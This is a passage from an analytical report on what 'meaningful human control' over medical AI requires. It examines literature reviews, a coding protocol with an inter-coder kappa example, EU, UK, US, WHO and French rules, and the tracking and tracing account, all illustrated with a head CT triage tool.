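Later reviews report related problems, but those discussed here don't repeat the count. Ratti and colleagues reviewed 164 articles from 2021 to 2023 and found that 85 (52%) did not specify an audience. They also examined 20 earlier reviews, whose terminology was so inconsistent that they had to combine labels such as "privacy" and "confidentiality" before counting. They concluded that general principles are increasingly unlikely to capture the ethical problems of particular medical uses. Their conclusion fits the 2023 findings, but they studied AI ethics in general, and an article that doesn't name an audience may still contain a precise account of control.

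In *From Algorithm to Policy*, Sabri and Alabdali (2026) mapped 3,780 articles on the governance and implementation of health AI. One of their four main themes was ethical frameworks with limited operational measures, and they describe a gap between principles and practice. Their sample is by far the largest, but their evidence about undefined terms is weaker because a map of publications and themes can't show whether a particular writer defined a particular term.

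The clearest change is in the theory. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, published in June 2026, makes the clinician responsible for judging, during a patient encounter, whether using an AI system is appropriate for that patient. This specifies who is responsible, when and for what purpose. Most passages in the 2023 sample did not specify when or for what purpose. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) adds the condition that clinicians and patients must be able to contribute what they know without undue limits. Outside medicine, Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, complains of a "plethora" of seemingly diverging versions of the concept.

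A reader in 2026 is more likely to find several conflicting accounts of control for medicine than none, so it would be wrong to quote the 2023 review as proof that no account exists today. Only a new count could show whether guidance has adopted any of them.

### What close reading can detect

Coders find answers to questions they chose beforehand. An analyst can use discourse analysis to find questions the coders didn't think to ask, by studying what a text takes for granted, who it is written for, and whose point of view it leaves out.

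In *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, Arbelaez Ossa, Milford and colleagues (2024) screened 179 document titles and analysed eight guidelines on AI in healthcare. They examined how the guidelines justify developing AI, how they construct the idea of ethical AI, and what roles they give to different people. A count of undefined terms would have caught some of their findings. For example, one guideline mentions a human in the loop without specifying who that is.

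A coder who looked for statements about control could complete the whole coding form and still miss other findings, such as a guideline's assumption that the hospital will buy the tool. The guidelines present AI as unavoidable and desirable, and only the World Health Organization's and, to some extent, the OECD's discuss whether to use it at all. The guidelines also present public trust as something to gain so that innovation can go ahead. Patients appear mainly as sources of data and as people who must come to trust the technology, and no guideline was written for patients or with them.

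Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, closely read one text, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a word whose meaning people leave open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. On their reading, lawyers, ethicists and industry could join one project only because "trustworthy" was vague.

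A coder looking for theoretical gaps who marks a term "unspecified" can't tell whether the writers forgot to define it, couldn't agree on a definition, or left it open deliberately, as some diplomats did with terms about weapons. The remedy depends on the reason. Writers who forgot can add a definition, but if defining the term would have split the coalition, asking for a definition reopens the dispute.

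Stamboliev and Christiaens also argue that industry's reading of "trustworthy" prevails in the guidelines. Part of their evidence is the checklist for assessing a system, which includes the question of whether "you" considered "the task allocation between the AI system and humans" for appropriate oversight and control. A coder would record that the guidelines cover oversight. But Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude from the other items that "you" must be an owner or manager of the company, since an ordinary user has no data sets to assess. The company therefore judges its own arrangements for oversight and control.

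Such readings are harder to check than counts. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues settled their interpretation by consensus within the team and warn that it doesn't extend to guidelines they did not include. Stamboliev and Christiaens start from a theory that every political coalition has one dominant member, so finding one doesn't test the theory. Their argument that industry is dominant depends on the passages they cite. A reader who doubts it can argue for another reading of those passages but has no error rate to consult.

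### What successive drafts can detect

A third approach is to follow a term over time. In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani searched more than 500 official EU documents, dated January 2018 to April 2025, for 15 phrases. They classed each document as preparatory, such as a white paper or opinion, or "actionable", such as a regulation. "Trustworthy AI" appeared in 149 documents, more than any other phrase, but only about 15% to 20% of its appearances were in actionable documents. The phrase seems to have been more useful for discussing policy than for writing law.

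The study's 15 phrases did not include "human control" or "human oversight", so it offers a method for this topic but no findings on it. Deoda and Natani also acknowledge weaknesses in the method. A keyword count does not distinguish a document that supports a concept from one that briefly criticises it. A phrase may become rarer because people have absorbed it into a broader one, as may have happened when "fair AI" and "explainable AI" gave way to "trustworthy AI". The category of actionable documents is also broad, since it includes proposed directives, which are not yet binding.

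Comparing successive drafts of one clause, as in the case of the weapons talks, avoids some of these problems. A keyword count would have missed the chair's change of word order in those talks, since each word still appeared as often as before. Delegates had to explain why they preferred one version to the other, which exposed the disagreement behind the change. But this method requires the drafts and a record of the discussion, which are rarely kept for hospital policies and almost never for brochures.

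### A protocol for repeating the count

The following procedure keeps the 2023 review's basic design but changes the parts that weakened its conclusions. A research team could apply it to hundreds of texts, and the hospital to the dozen or so documents about its head CT tool.

1. *Choose texts that people rely on.* For the hospital, these are the vendor's brochure, manual and contract, its own policy, and any law or professional guidance that the policy cites. Set a cut-off date, and record how many texts remain after each step so that a reader can add up the numbers.
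2. *Search for the idea under all its names.* Include "human oversight", "human in the loop", "human review" and "supervision" as well as "meaningful human control". Record which name each text uses, because two names may stand for different requirements.
3. *Note what each mention does.* Separate passing mentions from those in which the writer recommends something, imposes a duty or defends a system. Report the results for the two kinds separately.
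4. *Write the questions and decide what counts as an answer.* The hospital's five questions for its vendor are enough to begin with: who has control, for what purpose, when, how, and who judges whether it exists. "A human" should not count as an answer to "who". A committee may count, since, as *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* notes, oversight can consist of governance frameworks and monitoring procedures as well as supervision by individuals. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 article on clinical AI, offers finer questions about the "how": what information the reviewer has, whether they have authority to override or reverse a decision, and how they document the review.
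5. *Try the questions on a small batch.* Ratti and colleagues had two people extract data from 20 articles independently before the team settled its categories. Keep an "other" box and go back to it at the end. Theirs collected 114 entries, some of which turned into new categories, such as the loss of skills among medical staff.
6. *Have two people code everything separately.* They should read the whole text, including the parts that don't mention the term, and compare codes only when both have finished.
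7. *Report results by text as well as by passage*, with the coders' agreement on each question before they discussed their differences.
8. *Follow the references before calling a blank a gap.* If the hospital's policy leaves "when" open but cites a standard that answers it, the policy is inconvenient to use but has no gap on that point.

Suppose the hospital codes two sentences, one from the vendor's brochure and one from the manual. The brochure describes the tool as "under meaningful human control", which answers none of the five questions. A search for that phrase would miss the relevant chapter of the manual, which says that the reading radiologist can dismiss a flag before signing the report. This sentence answers who, when and how, but leaves purpose and judge blank. It also leaves all five questions blank for the reordered list, because dismissing a flag comes too late for a patient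 who has already waited.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders can agree on most passages because one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing their actual agreement with the agreement expected if each coder had used each code as often as they did, but assigned the codes to passages at random.

In an invented example, two people read 100 passages and decide whether each one indicates when control operates.

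| | Coder B: gives a time | Coder B: unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: gives a time | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Coder A: unspecified | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 10 + 80 = 90 of the 100 passages, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder used "unspecified" for 85% of the passages. If they had assigned labels at random at these rates, both would have chosen "unspecified" 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the time and "gives a time" 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the time. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.745.

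kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both coders had instead split the passages evenly between the two codes and still agreed on 90 of them, the expected agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.80. The lower kappa in the example reflects a real weakness, because the coders agreed on only 10 of the 20 passages in which at least one of them found a time.

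This matters for any count in which most passages are coded "unspecified". In the 2023 review's question about time, 146 of 168 passages were unspecified, and two coders assigning codes at random at that rate would agree on about 77% of passages. If 161 were unspecified, they would agree on 92%, so a report of "over 90% agreement" would be almost no evidence that the coding was reliable.

Researchers often treat a kappa above 0.8 as good and one between 0.6 and 0.8 as acceptable, but these limits are conventions. Reporting kappa for each question, with the table it was calculated from, is better than pooling everything into one figure, because high agreement on easy questions can hide low agreement on a hard one. Where a passage can have several codes, the coders should treat each code as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculate kappa for each.

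A low kappa is a reason to look at the disagreements before blaming the coders. They may have applied a loose coding rule differently, which a better rule would fix. Or they may have read the same sentence carefully and disagreed about what it requires, in which case the staff who have to follow it will probably disagree too. Kappa can also be high when both coders miss a gap, for example because they both accept "a human" as an answer to "who".

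## Reading what laws and health guidance require of human oversight

When a hospital's policy relies on a law to explain oversight, readers may also need to consult regulators' guidance, technical standards and court decisions on that law. They can judge how much these sources settle by checking whether they specify who oversees the system, for what purpose, with what power, when, and by what standard success is judged.

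### When an open term is ordinary legal drafting

Lawmakers often leave terms open deliberately. For example, drivers must take reasonable care, but no statute lists every careless way to drive. Judges have worked out what "reasonable care" requires over many cases, so a driver who texts at the wheel can't use the lack of a statutory definition as a defense.

In 1992 the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared open standards of this kind with precise rules, such as a speed limit. A rule takes more work to write because its drafters have to think through the cases beforehand, while a standard takes more work each time somebody applies it because that person has to work out what it requires. Rules therefore tend to be worth writing for situations that arise often and in similar form, and standards suit situations that are rare or varied.

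This is a good argument for leaving oversight open in a statute. The EU's AI Act covers software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers and reads scans. A rule that a person must approve every output might suit hiring but, as with the reading list, delay urgent care. People may also design systems just to meet a fixed number. If the Act required ten seconds of human attention per scan, a vendor could comply by adding a ten-second timer. But Kaplow's argument favours a precise rule inside one radiology department, where the same decision comes up hundreds of times a week. An open statute can work alongside exact local rules, but somebody has to write those rules.

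An open term in a law is ordinary drafting, rather than a theoretical gap, if the text gives a purpose that rules out some readings and somebody has the authority and the opportunity to choose among the rest. But judges can decide only the cases people bring, and a hospital may have to act years before the first one. Until then, the hospital has a gap to deal with, even if the lawmakers drafted sensibly.

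### What Article 14 requires of the vendor

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the head CT tool, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers. Its current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires them to design high-risk systems that people can oversee "effectively" during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

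The Article then lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Here is what each ability might mean for the head CT tool.

1. *Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it.* A radiologist would need to know which kinds of bleed the tool tends to miss, and notice if it suddenly stopped flagging anything.
2. *Remain aware of automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. An unflagged scan might look safer than it is.
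3. *Interpret the output correctly.* A flag could mean that a bleed is nearly certain, or only that the scan deserves an early look.
4. *Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.* The radiologist could dismiss a flag or move a scan back to its old place.
5. *Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.* If somebody switches the tool off, the reading list has to fall back on some other order.

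Article 14's list covers people's power over the tool more fully than most texts do, but it has weak points. The vendor must enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but a person can be aware of a bias without resisting it. The power to reverse the tool's ordering of patients helps only while they are still waiting, and Article 14 does not specify how often anyone must look at that ordering.

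The drafters wrote some requirements precisely. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so an auditor can check for two verifications. The two-person requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

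### What the hospital has to do

Article 26, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The hospital must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months in most cases. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk of the kind the Act describes even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

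The Article leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff, which makes sense because a teaching hospital and a small clinic have different people available at night. But the hospital then also decides which skills and how much support are necessary. A radiologist with forty scans waiting might reasonably argue that "support" includes a second radiologist.

Organisations can easily mistake assigning someone to oversee a tool for actual oversight. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. But a chart that names a person doesn't show that they have been trained on the tool, are on duty when it runs, or are allowed to switch it off.

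Article 26 deals with patients mainly through a duty to inform them. This duty covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, when they make or assist decisions about people, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Depending on how the authorities classify the head CT tool, the AI Act may not require anyone to tell patients that software is ordering the queue.

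### What "effectively overseen" leaves open

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that people who agree on what oversight is can still disagree about what makes it effective. At the hospital, "effective" could mean that the radiologist is able to correct the tool, that the radiologist does correct it when it is wrong, or that fewer patients come to harm. Oversight might be effective in the first sense but not the third. For example, a radiologist could dismiss every false flag while patients whose bleeds the tool missed kept waiting.

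The Act's stated aim is to minimise risk, so a button that never reduces any risk is hard to defend as effective oversight. But the Act also lists what people must be enabled to do, and the vendor can demonstrate those abilities before the hospital scans any patients. A vendor will probably rely on the list, while a lawyer for an injured patient will probably cite the aim. This is ordinary legal ambiguity, because a court can decide between the two readings.

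A different difficulty arises when the tool reorders the reading list, because this lowers one patient's risk by raising another's. "Minimise risks" could mean the lowest total harm, or that no patient should wait beyond some limit, and these readings may call for different designs. Article 14 doesn't specify which reading applies. A technical committee could write either into a standard, but its engineering expertise would not justify the choice. This is a theoretical gap, because people can agree on every fact about the tool and still not know whether the reordering complies.

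### When the duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates. Rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

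Medical devices belong to Annex I, so the head CT tool would normally fall under the 2028 date. But Annex III also includes systems for emergency patient triage, and a tool that decides which emergency department scan a radiologist reads next looks rather like a triage system. The hospital should ask the vendor which classification it relies on and why.

The Act may not apply to older products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that it covers systems already on the market before the cut-off only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus moves that cut-off to match the later dates, according to *EU AI Act News* on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. A vendor that sells the head CT tool in early 2028 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore never have to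 meet Article 14 for it. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, so the requirements may differ between public and private hospitals.

Despite the delay, Italy has introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required human oversight of high-risk systems, under a decree that took effect on 30 September 2026, as Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports. Criminal penalties weaken the case for open wording. A company can negotiate with a regulator over what "commensurate" means, but people should be able to know in advance which conduct is criminal.

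### Who is filling in the Act

The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, cover only how to decide which systems are high-risk. Guidance on complying with the requirements, including Article 14, is to follow separately. Neither is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Two points in the draft already matter to the hospital. First, as the Irish law firm Arthur Cox points out, a human role has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a vendor can't avoid Article 14 by promising that a radiologist will be involved. Second, the draft treats sales material, along with the instructions and technical documents, as evidence of a system's intended purpose. If the vendor's brochure promotes the tool for emergencies and the manual excludes them, the exclusion may not protect the vendor.

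Most of the detail will come from technical standards. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards, which the Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. In effect, regulators assume that the company meets the matching legal requirement unless somebody shows otherwise. The Commission has listed the first such standard for the AI Act, but Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it covers quality management under Article 17. Citing it as evidence of good oversight would be a mistake.

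The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, shows how much the committee wants to specify. It lists sections on the time available to react, overloaded staff, reviewing who has been assigned to oversee the system, and testing for automation bias. The draft sorts oversight into review after the event, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has a section on cases in which nobody could intervene in real time.

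These headings deal with "when" much more directly than Article 14. They don't show how demanding the requirements are, and the text may change, since the German consultation closed only on 7 October 2026. The draft also isn't specific to any sector, so it can require a vendor to work out how quickly somebody must react, but someone with clinical knowledge still has to decide how many minutes a patient with a possible bleed can wait.

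An auditor should check which document a vendor is citing. In February 2026 the German engineering association VDE expected the requirements to appear in Part 1 of the standard (*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*, 2026), but they are now in Part 3. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on the same subject, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as open for comment until February 2026. Following an international standard does not by itself bring the European presumption of conformity. VDE also notes that the technical documentation for a high-risk system must include an assessment of its oversight measures. The hospital can ask for that assessment now, whatever the legal deadline.

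Medical devices remain under the full high-risk framework, but the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight, where product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify any limits, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A hospital therefore can't be sure that every duty in Article 14 will apply to its tool in 2028. The EU's medical device regulators and its AI Board issued joint questions and answers on combining the two sets of rules in June 2025, but these predate the amendments.

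### How "solely automated" rewards a nominal human role

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions only where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The conditions are stricter if the decision relies on health data.

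The difficulty is the word "solely" in Article 22. If a bank's software rejects loan applications by itself, the Article applies, and the bank has to justify the arrangement and offer applicants a way to challenge it. Now suppose the bank pays a clerk to press "confirm" after each rejection. If that click counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the bank owes applicants none of the Article's protections, even though the clerk never changes the outcome.

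In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who acts as a gate, without whom no decision can take effect, from one who acts as a switch and can change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. The clerk is a gate, and a compulsory sign-off remains a gate "however routine". Lawyers often read Article 22 as requiring a gate. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch who is prepared and able to intervene. The radiologist who signs every head CT report is a gate for the report, but at best a switch for the order of the reading list.

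*Humanwashing* argues that most AI systems in use probably involve a person and so fall outside the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR. That point is fair, but the paper goes too far in suggesting that people then have no GDPR protection at all. The organisation still needs a lawful basis for using their data, for example, and people can still ask for a copy of it.

In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Because "solely" is an open legal term, the authorities could interpret it to fit the purpose of the Article without amending the law.

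### What the Court decided about credit scores

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain its data and scoring. SCHUFA gave the score and an outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

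If the Court had accepted that argument, the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender, which did make one, didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges saw a risk that the law would be circumvented. They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

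So the Court considered what determined the outcome, not just the formal division of labour. A decision can be automated even if a person acts at the end of the process, because it may already have been made at an earlier stage. The judgment did not ban credit scoring, and the German court still had to examine whether national law provided a valid exception.

The Court put no number on "draws strongly", so a lender that follows the score in 70% of cases can't tell from the judgment whether it meets that description. The Court also didn't have to describe what a good human review looks like. Later cases can answer these questions, but the process is slow. The GDPR had applied for more than five years before the SCHUFA judgment.

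By the same reasoning, if the reading list almost always follows the head CT tool's flags, a patient whose bleed the tool missed could argue that the significant decision was the ordering of the list, and that the radiologist's signature came too late to count. This would extend the judgment, which was about contracts, and the patient would have to show that the delay had a significant effect. If the hospital replied that "a radiologist reads every scan", it would be explaining how the report is produced without addressing the patient's complaint about the wait.

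The text of Article 22 may change too. The Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 as part of wider changes to the EU's digital rules. Arthur Cox reports that the Council of the European Union has since agreed its position on the data protection proposals.

### What makes human involvement meaningful in the UK

Britain's version of the rule, set by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A bank no longer falls outside the rule merely because a clerk confirms every decision, but someone still has to decide what "meaningful" requires.

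Most of that work falls to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In its guidance on AI, much of which predates the Act, the ICO expects reviewers to check a system's recommendation actively rather than apply it routinely. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they should consider it along with all the available input data and other relevant factors. The ICO warns that a review may not be meaningful because of automation bias or because people cannot interpret the system.

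Under the guidance, the ICO may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Frequent agreement proves little by itself, because careful reviewers of a very accurate tool and careless reviewers of a bad one would both agree with the tool nearly all the time.

The ICO has therefore done much of the theoretical work needed to define "meaningful". The remaining questions are mostly about degree, such as how much evidence of assessment is enough, and regulators are used to settling these. An organisation elsewhere could borrow the ICO's criteria, but it should say so and check that they suit its purpose. The ICO wrote them to protect people from automated decisions about them, but a hospital also has to protect patients whose scans the tool never flagged.

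### How US regulators treat decision support

In the United States, a human role can take medical software out of device regulation. The law sets four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in guidance. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and it must work with medical information. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

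This gives developers an incentive similar to the one in Article 22, but the exemption is harder to qualify for. The developer has to give the reasons for a recommendation in a form that the clinician can check, so the clinician's approval alone is not enough. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA was also wary of software for urgent decisions, because a clinician who is short of time may accept a recommendation without reviewing it. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation, but only Congress can change the criteria themselves.

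The criterion still requires only that a doctor be able to review the evidence, so a developer can satisfy it by displaying the evidence, whether or not a busy doctor reads it. "Rely primarily" is open to interpretation in the same way as "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment. This is ordinary legal openness, because the FDA can clarify the phrase through guidance and individual decisions.

The head CT tool fails the first criterion because it analyses images, and human review cannot exempt it. It falls under a separate FDA device category for software that helps to prioritise radiological images. The category's definition requires that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and that it runs in parallel with standard care, which remains the default for every case.

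Of all the texts discussed here, this one comes closest to the hospital's problem. Its definition guarantees that a radiologist will eventually look at every scan, whatever the tool's output, but not how soon. It does nothing to prevent a patient's scan from dropping from third place in the queue to ninth.

### What the international health bodies require

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its main guidance on the ethics of AI for health in 2021. Its first principle is to protect human autonomy, by which the WHO means that people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. The WHO allows the degree of oversight to vary with risk but insists that oversight "should always be meaningful". Some of its suggestions are fairly concrete, such as deciding whether to use an AI system for a particular decision, varying how much discretion the clinician keeps, or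 making sure that a clinician can override the system.

However, these are examples of what oversight could include, not minimum requirements. The WHO doesn't specify which of them a hospital needs, or whether the order in which doctors read scans counts as a medical decision. If it does, a strict reader could conclude that no tool may reorder the list by itself. Otherwise, the principle may apply to the head CT tool only when the radiologist writes the report.

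The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, is clearer about who should be in charge. It wants physicians to remain responsible for clinical decisions, and it prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that the technology should support their judgement, not replace it. One would expect doctors to take this position. It may still be right, but it leaves out the managers and engineers who also affect how the head CT tool works.

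Open wording has a different effect in health guidance than in a statute. The WHO has good reason to write in general terms because it advises countries with very different health systems. A detailed rule for radiology departments in Germany might be useless in a rural clinic with no radiologist. But no court hears disputes about what the WHO meant, and no inspector enforces its principles as such, so a health ministry, regulator or hospital has to adopt a reading before a principle requires anything definite. If a hospital's policy cites the WHO for "meaningful" oversight without defining the term, the policy has a theoretical gap.

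### France's "human guarantee"

French writers on medical ethics have tried to turn human oversight into an institution. In 2018, the national ethics committee supported a "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*) for digital health, under which people supervise an algorithm at critical points before and after it enters use. One proposal is a standing panel of professionals and patients' representatives that regularly reviews a sample of the system's past cases. The WHO adopted the idea in its guidance under the name "human warranty", with doctors, patients and designers choosing the points of supervision together.

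The panel settles when people review the system's past work and who judges whether control exists, which most other texts leave unspecified. During a night shift, the radiologist on duty sees the tool's flags and can dismiss the false ones, but can't see which bleeds the tool missed. With a month of reports, the panel could find those bleeds and work out how long the patients waited. It couldn't help those patients, but it could recommend a different threshold or tell the hospital to stop using the tool.

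The law France passed in 2021 is narrower than the idea of a "human guarantee". Under the public health code, a professional who uses a medical device based on machine learning must make sure the patient has been informed. Professionals must have access to the patient's data and the results, and the designers must make the system's workings explainable to its users. These duties are useful, and an inspector could check most of them. But the provision doesn't set up a panel, require anyone to review past cases, or give a standard for judging success. A vendor who claims to offer a "human guarantee" may mean the statutory duties, a working panel, or neither, so the hospital should ask which one the vendor means.

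### The answers side by side

The table gives the answers in the texts themselves, along with regulators' guidance where the row mentions it.

| Text | Who oversees? | For what purpose? | With what power? | When? | How does anyone judge success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns, with competence, training, authority and support | To prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | To disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | While the system is in use | Oversight must be effective; no measure |
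| GDPR, Article 22 | Somebody acting for the organisation | To safeguard the rights and interests of the person affected | To intervene; extent unspecified | In taking the decision, or afterwards when the person asks | No test |
| UK law with ICO guidance | A reviewer with authority and competence | The same as under the GDPR | To go against the recommendation | In taking the decision | Evidence of genuine assessment |
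| US criteria for exempt decision support | A health professional | To avoid primary reliance on the software | To review the basis of a recommendation | Before acting on it | Whether review is possible, not whether it happens |
| WHO guidance | Clinicians and patients, with designers | To protect autonomy and keep people responsible | To override, or decide not to use the system | During development and use | Oversight must be meaningful; no measure |
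| French public health code | The professional who uses the device | To keep patients and professionals informed | To see the data and results | When using the device | No test |

The last column is the weakest, because only the UK row has a test of what reviewers actually do, and the ICO has not said how much evidence is enough. For the AI Act, the draft standard may provide part of the answer before August 2028, and national authorities and courts can provide more once the duties apply. The hospital can reasonably leave some questions to them, such as what "commensurate" means for devices in general.

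None of the six rows limits how long a patient with an unflagged scan may wait, and no committee or regulator discussed here has the job of setting that limit for a particular emergency department. If the hospital buys the head CT tool, its own doctors will have to choose the limit and defend it.

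## Comparing rival accounts of human control

The hospital's doctors will have to work out for themselves what control of the head CT tool requires, but they can draw on existing work. Since 2018, philosophers, engineers and psychologists have proposed conceptions of human control that are more detailed than the laws. They had different purposes, and some arrangements count as human control under one conception but not under another.

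### Why being in the loop is not enough

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wanted to explain how people can let machines act more independently without taking unreasonable risks or leaving nobody responsible for the results. They began by rejecting two simpler ideas of control.

One account requires only that a person be in the loop. But that person may be able to affect part of a process and not the parts that matter more morally. Or they may have too little information and too few options, like an operator whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on. At the hospital, a person may dismiss a false flag too late to help patients further down the list.

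On the other account, people have control if their deliberate actions make a real difference to the outcome. This account also fails when people can't respond properly under the circumstances or don't know what the system can do. A junior doctor who switches the tool on for the night shift helps to cause every change it makes to the reading list. But if nobody has told the doctor which bleeds the tool misses, it would be odd to say that the doctor controls which patients wait.

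Criminal law gives a further reason to require more than a causal link between a person and the harm. Some legal liability requires little more than having caused the harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacked these may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

Writers on weapons had already proposed simpler rules. Some held that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while one thought proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought such proposals were hard to assess without a fuller account of what meaningful human control is.

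Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on a theory from the philosophy of free will, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's "guidance control". It falls between two other positions. Some philosophers believe that people are responsible only because they have a special power to escape causal influences, in which case handing a decision to a machine might seem to end human responsibility for it. Sceptics believe that nobody is ever responsible, which would make the inquiry pointless. Under guidance control, as Kozlovski explains it, people are responsible for an action if they could recognise and respond to the reasons for and against it, and if the decision was truly their own rather than the product of, say, drugs or brainwashing. Tracking and tracing adapt these two requirements to actions that people carry out through machines.

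### Tracking and tracing

Tracking requires a system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts, in the sense that the system would behave differently if the reasons were different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, which tracks only temperature because its mercury moves with temperature and not with humidity. Similarly, somebody who accepts new jobs only because they pay more is tracking money, not the work.

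The head CT tool tracks signs of bleeding, but doctors have other reasons to read a scan early. If a patient may have had a stroke caused by a clot, doctors need to rule out bleeding before they give a drug that dissolves the clot, and brain tissue can die with every minute of delay. The tool finds no bleed on that patient's scan, leaves it unflagged, and moves other scans ahead of it. It would do the same however much the doctors cared about clots, so it doesn't track that reason. The hospital could still satisfy the condition, because the "system" in this theory includes the people and rules around the software. For example, the hospital could let emergency doctors keep an urgent scan at the top of the list.

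Tracing concerns the people involved with a system. The abstract of the 2018 paper describes it as the possibility of tracing an outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, quotes the paper's full condition, which is stricter and requires the system's actions to be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" in somebody who designs or interacts with it. That person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it.

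Later users often omit the requirement of understanding, as Hille and colleagues noticed in health texts. This mistake is easy to make from the abstracts alone. Even the abstract of a 2022 paper on driving, which shares an author with the original, requires only that any dangerous event can be "related to a human actor". A vendor who relied on these abstracts could think that a log of names is enough, but it would not meet the full condition. A test driver was present when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Kozlovski points out that just naming that driver, or a software engineer, as the responsible person would not have achieved tracing. The person needs suitable training, and the system's design must make it feasible for them to act on their responsibility.

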